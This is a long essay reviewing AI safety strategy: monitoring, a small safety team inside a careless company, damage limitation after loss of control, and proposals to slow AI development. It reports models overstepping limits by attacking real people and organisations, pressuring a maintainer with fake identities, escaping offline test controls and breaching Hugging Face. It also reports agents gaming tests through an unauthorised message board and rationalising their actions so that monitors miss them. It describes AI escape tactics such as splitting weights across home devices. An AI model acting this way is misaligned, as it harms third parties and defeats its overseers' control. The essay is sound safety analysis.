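UK AISI had let a judgment of this kind go out of date. That month it tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, it let them use the internet and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

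In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. But nobody had built monitoring to watch the test live. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also says the safety margin in several cases was narrow and depended on people being alert.

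An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. These reassuring results were a poor guide to what a different model would do with a hard problem and an internet connection.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered direct questions correctly, stating that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued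 the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three of them. Even so, a company shouldn't treat a model's sensible answers about right and wrong as evidence of what it will do on a long, difficult task.

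The findings are also bad news for monitoring, because Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. Anthropic had already noted this danger after an earlier incident of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in that incident, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic called the model's behaviour in the AISI test severe.

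Newer models are hard to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, in separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 was, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing around it is real.

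AISI had given its models internet access, but OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its internal cybersecurity tests offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these agents got past the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

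The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Scientific American, rejected the description "rogue" because the system had a task and cheated to do it. His point about motive is fair, but a company has to support the same claim either way, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether the agents were seeking power or a better score.

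OpenAI already had a promising safeguard in automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them in many training runs and most internal coding work but hadn't turned them on for these tests. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This finding may somewhat overstate how well the earlier monitors would have worked, since OpenAI had improved them with what it learned from the incident. The tests had also run without the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product, which in a later experiment could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

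An OpenAI team had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm came eight days later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

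So a monitor that was running might have missed behaviour like Mythos 5's. OpenAI had a monitor that would probably have worked, but wasn't using it on the riskiest tests. Both incidents happened with safeguards deliberately reduced, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so we can't get a rate from these incidents to compare with Shlegeris's 1%. But a company's claim has to cover its tests as well as its products, because it runs its strongest models in tests first.

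The incident created political will that the warnings in May had not, and OpenAI did more in response than one might expect from a company in a race. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays.

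### Ten concerned people in a careless company

Shlegeris's hardest case is a company whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously, least of all scheming. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little standing, and nobody will delay a product for them. Like staff at many start-ups, they have some freedom to start projects, as long as it's easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

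They have the same three aims as a responsible company, on a smaller scale. They can gather concrete evidence of danger, so that others become willing to do more. They can install measures that make an escape or another disaster less likely. And they can do alignment research, in the hope of producing a model that people can hand work to with as little worry as possible.

Safety measures must use little computing power, because Shlegeris imagines the group having about 3% of the company's total. They must also require almost nothing of anyone outside the group, since colleagues will have a measure removed if it gets in their way. The group can make its own work as complicated as it likes, as long as nobody else has to deal with the complexity. This is one reason Shlegeris favours research on monitoring, much of which a single team can do by itself.

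Outsiders can do much of the preparation. During the dangerous period, far more worried people will be outside the company than inside it, at universities, nonprofits and other AI companies. Shlegeris wants them to produce "exportable" research, which the ten could use with little money and few staff. A monitoring tool that took outsiders two years to build might take the ten a week to install. Outsiders can also start this research now, before anyone knows which company will be in front. A commenter on the essay objected that a careless company may be sceptical of research done elsewhere, as well as blocking publication of research on its own dangers.

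Several readers thought Shlegeris had given the group too much computing power. The person who had argued for 3% explained in the comments that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1% by headcount, but could get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring the company's own use of AI, would be easy to defend on other grounds. Rohin Shah, drawing partly on experience at Google, started from the same 1% but estimated 0.3%, because the group wouldn't be doing the kind of work that needs the most computing power and the company would consider its projects less useful than everyone else's. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its "superalignment" team, and said the company then withdrew that promise.

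The lower figures seem more realistic for a company that doesn't care about the subject. Whether this matters depends on the project. If monitoring everything took 1% of the company's computing power, a 3% budget would cover it easily and a 1% budget would just cover it. With 0.3%, the group could check only about a third of the activity. It would still have a good chance of noticing something that went on for days, as both July incidents did, but it could easily miss a single harmful act. Shah also thought the group could do useful work with 0.3%, and didn't consider the number central to the disagreement.

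Shah's main objection was that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting other people's work, because large companies run on complicated, fragile systems and even finding out how one works means bothering the people who run it. Shlegeris replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the group would mostly be dealing with AI used inside the company. Shah allowed one possible exception, reviewing the company's internal AI use after the fact, perhaps combined with analysis that the company would find useful anyway.

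The OpenAI incident supports both of them. Few safety measures take less effort or disrupt work less than turning on an existing monitor for more tests, and doing so would probably have given more than a day's warning. But OpenAI already had a warning in May, and it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. An alert is useful only if it interrupts somebody, and a rule that lets staff stop a colleague's experiment within 30 minutes is the sort of burden that a careless company would remove. The ten could probably detect a problem, but they would have much more trouble getting anyone to stop.

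Other commenters listed ways the group could lose even that ability. The company might keep its teams separate, so nobody in the group would know what the riskiest projects involved. It might stop hiring people worried about misalignment because it thought they caused trouble. Or AI might do so much of the work that a small inner circle could run the important project in secret. Shlegeris accepts that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than most safety researchers have. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff.

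### Dismissals and outside assessors

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

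The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company's stated objection was to the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dismissals weaken the assumption that a company will find it easier to put up with worried employees than to fire them, although OpenAI differs from the company in Shlegeris's scenario. It employs more safety staff and had just delayed its largest training run for safety reasons. If OpenAI's account is right, the ten employees in the scenario would have to be very careful about what they told outsiders, which would make it harder for outsiders to design research the ten can use. If the researchers' account is right, the ten could lose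 their jobs for gathering evidence of risk, before they had installed anything.

Outside assessors can do some of that work and have less at stake, but what they can find depends on the terms the developer sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. The plan was for two days. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* notes that OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May, the decision to resume testing and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network,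 so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about them.

Access improved that autumn. On 15 October, six days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic said it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. They also received company hardware and a place to work, according to Kanehiro Akinai's report for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over METR's review of the August report, but can still require narrow redactions. Such redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of the speed of Anthropic's AI research. But METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see the gaps.

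In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement came about five weeks after the dismissals, which Korbak says were over contact with METR. The agreements give outsiders an official channel, which is safer for everyone than relying on employees to judge what they may share.

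Assessors can help with the first of the ten people's aims, perhaps more effectively than the ten could, because the company doesn't control the assessors' careers. They are less help with the second. An assessor might report that a dangerous test is running without a monitor, but somebody inside the company would still have to turn the monitor on and act on its alerts. The arrangements are also voluntary, and the companies that have accepted them already take misalignment more seriously than the one Shlegeris describes. A careless company might refuse to let assessors in. Its ten worried employees could then rely only on each other and on whatever research outsiders had made easy to use.

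## Limiting the damage if alignment fails

Ten worried employees may not be enough to keep a careless company safe, and even a company that takes safety seriously may run out of time. Some people therefore try to limit the harm if a misaligned system escapes, or if somebody uses a powerful one to attack a hospital or a power grid, whether or not anyone can make these events less likely.

### From a contained incident to the worst outcomes

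How much people can still protect depends on how bad the failure is and whether they can reverse it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence, and sorts them into three groups. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to end. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

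The permanent outcomes also differ. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that people could lose control for good and still survive, perhaps in a dystopia or with no say in their own future. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Anyone who gives suffering much weight would consider such an outcome worse than extinction.

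| Outcome | Can people regain control? | What still helps | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contained incident** | Yes, at modest cost | Monitoring and a working off switch | Everything outside the affected systems |
| **Large but recoverable disaster** | Yes, at great cost | Resilience and recovery | Lives, and the chance to change course |
| **Permanent loss of control** | No | Fail-safe design | Survival, and perhaps a decent life for the survivors |
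| **Vast suffering** | No | Fail-safe design | The minds that would otherwise suffer |

The most important boundary is between the second and third rows, because beyond it nobody can correct a mistake. Gruetzemacher wants to move as many scenarios as possible back across it, so that regaining control becomes extremely difficult instead of impossible.

### Making attacks and accidents survivable

Resilience work assumes that dangerous AI will spread whatever the most careful developers do, because they can put safeguards only on their own models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend preparing society for a given AI capability as well as trying to restrict it. They expect restriction to get harder as training gets cheaper. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was estimated to cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later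 another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Society can intervene at several points. To protect a power grid, for example, governments can make attacks harder to attempt by detecting intruders early and cooperating to prosecute them. Engineers can use AI to find and repair security holes, so that more attacks fail. If an attack succeeds, backup generators keep hospitals running, and staff who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner. A generator helps whether the attacker was a terrorist or a misaligned model, so a hospital can install one without deciding how hard alignment is.

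Using AI for defence works best if defenders get the strongest models first. If widely available models are six months behind the best ones, a power company with access to the best model has six months to find and fix its security holes before attackers get the same ability. If the repairs take nine months, the company is exposed for three. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want developers to release models in stages and governments to help defenders use them.

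The defenders' advantage disappears if the attacker is the leading developer's own model. Physical backups might still help, but only if the model can't disable them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which AI slowly replaces human labour and thinking until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Backups don't help here because there is no attack to survive. Bernardi and colleagues suggest addressing this danger by requiring human approval of high-stakes decisions and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up monopolies.

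Resilience has gained supporters since 2024, partly because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well a society could cope, which would at least show where it is weakest.

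The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the screening of synthetic DNA orders as an example of resilience, because it could stop somebody from building a pathogen that AI had helped to design. But the report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Responses can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking after they understood them. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a programme that starts now has time for restart drills and security repairs, but probably not for rebuilding a power grid.

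### Shutting systems down and starting again

The aim of recovery is to end a failure while people still can. Gruetzemacher divides the work that follows detection into containment, removal of the threat, and restoration. Containment means cutting the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. People have to remove the threat before restoring those services, because otherwise the AI can resume operating.

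How to contain a failure depends on whether the AI resists containment. In an accident, for example, trading agents might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market is falling, because the danger ends once the systems are disconnected from one another. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the AI by default. Against an AI that resists, governments would need to escalate in steps, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or power, and to keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

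One of Gruetzemacher's proposals is to build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. The check would be in the hardware so that software couldn't override it. In a crisis, people could stop all the robots by withholding permission, instead of having to find and disable each one.

Large shutdowns are dangerous in themselves. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use one only when the damage it would prevent is about as large as the damage it would cause. Officials will rarely be sure, so the rule also needs probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *e* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *H* the harm it would then prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when

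*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200 billion shutdown would be certain to prevent $1 trillion of harm. Officials should act once they are more than 20% sure of the threat. If good backups at hospitals and food suppliers cut the cost of the shutdown to $50 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Resilience therefore lets people act earlier and on weaker evidence, which could matter a great deal if an AI is spreading. But if the shutdown has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double.

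Recovery measures no longer help once an AI has copies that people can't find, or controls the systems they would use to stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the emergency seems to be over. Replacing all the affected networks and computers would almost certainly remove it, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

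Governments don't seem ready even for the easier cases. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials. They faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and learned, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted secure communications, backup infrastructure and a response plan written in advance, but thought the country had no such plan. Many said that once agents had spread so widely, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

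Exercises like these can show what officials are missing, but not whether a shutdown would work. Other evidence is scarce because nobody can turn off a country's networks as a test. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has explored three options against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found that a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult.

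Some governments have begun to plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, yet reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

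### Shaping the failure in advance

Even if people permanently lose control of an AI, how they trained it may still affect what it does. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that preventing the worst outcomes may be much easier than alignment, because it means avoiding a few disasters instead of achieving one very specific success. For example, an AI with no interest in people might build vast numbers of digital workers or run detailed simulations of evolution, and it would have no reason to care if those systems could suffer.

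One of Gloor's proposals is to give an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. This looks harder to carry out now than it did when Gloor proposed it in 2016, because developers now build their leading systems by training large language models, and they can't write a second goal into such a model and be sure it will take effect.

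Gloor also warns about near misses, in which developers almost succeed at alignment. An AI that cares about people but is mistaken about what is good for them might fill the universe with miserable creatures that an AI with no interest in people might never create. This complicates the case for partial alignment, since making an AI's values somewhat closer to ours could raise the odds of both a good future and a terrible one. Gloor therefore wants researchers to first fix the flaws that could lead to the worst near misses.

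Lukas Finnveden's backup plans, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), suit trained models better. Finnveden asks which traits people could give an AI even if they couldn't make it obedient. They might prevent spite, a desire to frustrate others' wishes for its own sake, by not training the AI only on zero-sum games. They could also try to make it open to bargaining. If an escaped AI had a fair but uncertain chance of taking over, both sides might prefer a deal to a fight. Even slight concern for people could be valuable, because an AI could leave us the solar system while giving up only a negligible share of the resources within its reach.

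Another idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that anyone making threats has a harmless target. Suppose an AI negotiator cared as much about keeping a worthless digital token as about protecting its owners from a blackmailer. The blackmailer could get the same result by threatening the token. If the talks failed, the blackmailer would destroy the token instead of harming the owners.

To put the broader plan into practice, developers could train several models in different ways, test them all for spite and other traits, and use the best one. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort" with a large chance of failing, partly because models might realise what the testers wanted and fake it. Good traits don't have to weaken as a model's abilities grow, so this work could in principle help even with a superintelligence. But it fails if the traits don't carry over to a world in which people have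 lost control, which nobody can test beforehand, or if the AI leaves them out when designing its successors.

Researchers also disagree about which traits would help. Finnveden suggests that an AI might get on better with others if each extra unit of resources were worth less to it than the last, presumably because it would have less reason to fight over everything. Gloor thinks an AI with easily satisfied goals could be more dangerous in one respect. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have little to spare for anything else, while one that only wanted to protect a single paperclip could devote a galaxy to simulations and security. Gloor adds that the second AI might be easier to bargain with. Until researchers know which effect is larger, developers have no clear reason to train for either trait.

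*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes the approach as mostly theoretical so far. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested it for the ten employees if they can neither contain their company's models nor align them, but wasn't sure it was realistic. Gloor expects fail-safe measures to be easiest to introduce where developers already take the risks seriously, which is not the case at the company that would need them most.

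### Whether anything survives a superintelligence

Many people think damage limitation is pointless because a hostile superintelligence would defeat any defence. Gruetzemacher blames this assumption for the shortage of work on managing a loss of control, and cites Yudkowsky and Soares as holding it. If they are right, generators and off switches are useless against the systems that could end humanity.

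In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND reply that even a superintelligence has to obey physics and mathematics. For example, it can't decipher a message encrypted with a truly random key that the senders use only once. It would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over, and either attempt could expose the AI. They offer this as a hypothesis, and claim only that such defences might delay an attack and make it easier to detect.

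Requiring more people to approve access to a system helps only if they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose an AI has to persuade five people to open a system, and has a 30% chance with each. If their decisions are independent, each attempt has about one chance in 400 of persuading all five. If the AI can keep trying, but each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing it and ending the attack, the chance that it eventually succeeds is about 2.4%. But if an argument that works on one of the five works on them all, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the chance that the AI eventually succeeds rises to about 81%.

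*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critique of the RAND work, accepts the aim but doubts the safeguards. Keeping computers off the internet may not protect them, since Stuxnet, malware made by people, reached computers that had no connection to it. Other defences fail if somebody inside can be tricked, and none would stop an attack based on science that people haven't discovered. Installing the safeguards across power plants, water supplies and weapons could take years, and AI abilities might rise too quickly to allow that. The critique still favours trying, because a defence that stopped AI from doing harm would work no matter who had built the AI.

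A stronger reply is that many failures won't involve a superintelligence in full control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as several abilities, including setting goals, noticing what a system is doing and intervening. People can lose one of these while keeping others. The models that attacked real organisations in July 2026 had evaded human monitoring, but staff could still switch them off. Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when people could still stop it, before it has set up copies elsewhere.

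A misaligned AI might act before it is sure to win. Gruetzemacher argues that it may take a large gamble if it expects its developers to replace it soon. Damage limitation is therefore most useful while AI is strong enough to do serious harm but weak enough to lose. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and fast AI progress could shorten it to months.

### Whether a safety net encourages risk

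People who feel protected often take more risks. Economists call one version of this moral hazard: someone becomes less careful because others will bear part of the loss. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study that linked mandatory seat-belt laws to more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the laws' benefit, and later research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers with car insurance.

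If a safety net halves the damage from every kind of failure, failures would have to become twice as frequent to cancel the benefit. A smaller increase can outweigh the benefit if the net protects against only some kinds of failure. Suppose a company's model has a 2% chance of causing a recoverable disaster and a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, and the safety net halves the damage from the disaster but does nothing about the loss of control. If the company then takes a fifth more risk of both kinds, the expected damage from recoverable disasters still falls by 40%, but the chance of permanently losing control rises from 1% to 1.2%. A planner who cares mostly about permanent loss of control would be worse off.

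Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers become less careful when failures would do less damage. Evidence from drivers is a poor guide, because a reckless driver can die in the crash, whereas a developer can pass most of the damage on to other people. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) similarly argues that when software can cheaply undo AI agents' mistakes, the developers who gain from taking shortcuts don't pay for all the repairs. But a company that already ignores the harm it does to others can't become much less careful. Governments may be more susceptible, since good emergency plans could make new safety rules seem less urgent.

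Some supporters of resilience want to use it to accept more risk. For Bernardi and colleagues, one advantage of better preparation is that society could allow developers to release more models openly. That trade is reasonable for harms that the preparations cover, but making hospitals able to survive a cyberattack doesn't justify releasing a model that might be scheming.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the worry much further. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher, so her fall will be worse. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain, and a later failure would involve a more powerful system, then measures that only postpone it do harm. Monitoring an untrusted model could do this kind of harm by letting a company move on to stronger models without an early scare.

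Damage limitation is one of the replies they consider, because it can make an AI failure less harmful without helping AI become more capable. They think this reply faces serious difficulties too, one being that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment. Developers may also decide to build more capable systems if they know safeguards are in place. The argument this reply addresses weakens considerably if failure isn't certain, since a delay might then give researchers time to prevent it.

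A disaster that people survive can also make them more careful. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis, just as the Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. Better preparation keeps more people alive to learn from a disaster, but it may also make the disaster seem less alarming. Airlines deal with this by recording near misses, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* recommends something similar for AI agents, counting each mistake against the agent that made it, even if the mistake is later undone. Regulators could apply the same principle to developers, and let a company take credit for society's defences only for harms those defences have been tested against, which are few so far.

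## Making delay the goal

Partial alignment, monitoring and damage limitation all assume that the race will continue. Some people think it is too early to give up on slowing it. If researchers have eighteen months to do five years of work, these people would rather give them more time than settle for less work.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic argument for delay. If someone accepts that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by greatly restraining AI development, but still opposes restraint, their plan for those scenarios is in effect to die. Handing most alignment work to AI doesn't change this, because the AI needs time too. The argument is a good reason to have a way of slowing down, but it doesn't show that anyone can get one or that people would use the time well.

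### MIRI's turn to policy

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It began a new research push in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed".

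In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Senator Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doom was. MIRI still considered policy "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

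Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, objected in a footnote that research was MIRI's real strength, and that technical work on safety standards would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later there is no treaty, so her doubt about the timing was justified. A reader of the update thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which would make the failures so far weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

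MIRI's main aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Its second choice is an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means for governments to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher describe a halt as the most credible way to avoid extinction and list what governments would need to learn first, such as which chips to monitor, how to enforce a long ban through controls on those chips, and what to do in an emergency. An off switch delays nothing until somebody uses it, but people can agree to build one even if they disagree about whether a halt is necessary.

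*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is strict enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

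A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If researchers need only a third as much computing power each year to get the same result, then after four years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would take 81 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Recent evidence supports them on this point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

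Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. But they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps two years.

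### Plan A's slower climb

*AI 2040*'s Plan A would slow AI down without stopping it permanently. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes its four principles. The first is to gain time by banning the very fast progress that would come from automating AI research. The second is to make the research public, including training methods and alignment techniques, while keeping customers' conversations private. The third is to let companies in many countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. The fourth is to make progress reversible, so that neither side gains from breaking the deal.

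Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. It reports an estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and sellers keep records. The two countries would move these chips to sites that both can inspect, and would control new ones at the few factories able to make them. AI would then improve under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it would match top human experts. Progress would pause at that level while vast numbers of these systems worked on alignment under close guard. If they didn't solve the problem, the pause could continue indefinitely.

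The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. This is a little higher than the 3–15% in Lifland's comparison of the lettered plans, perhaps because the authors' estimate includes deals that only resemble Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks that even with such a deal, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The chance of both getting a deal and avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 4–17%.

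A deal can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If that risk is 60%, a deal would lower it by 45 percentage points, and a campaign that raised the chance of a deal from 10% to 12% would lower the overall risk by 0.9 points. If the chance of a deal stayed at 10%, a safety team would achieve the same reduction by lowering the risk in the racing world from 60% to 59%.

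The length of a delay may matter less than how well it is used. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced only by limits on computing power, and 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well. By these guesses, the crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and using the ten years well adds another 45.

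The essay suggests three ways to use the time well. People can get more safety work out of capable AI. They can study systems similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous. If a long pause had come before the current kind of language model existed, most of its findings would probably have been useless. They can also accept a higher safety tax. For example, developers could all agree to keep their models' reasoning readable and use more computing power to make up for the lost performance. A five-year slowdown that did all this could reduce the risk more than a ten-year one that didn't.

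### A halt or a climb

Much of the disagreement is about how much delay improves the chance that alignment succeeds, and how quickly. If the chance rises steeply in the first few months, a company can do a lot of good by using its lead to slow down. If it rises over a decade, the world needs something like Plan A. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would barely rise with people at their present level of ability, and that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent and then let them work on alignment.

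The choice also depends on how long a deal would last, because people can't keep climbing a slow curve after it collapses. A simple model shows how these factors combine. Suppose researchers solve alignment at a yearly rate *r*, the deal breaks down at a rate *b*, and the AI people are using causes a disaster at a rate *d*. If the rates are constant, the chance that the solution comes first is

*r* / (*r* + *b* + *d*).

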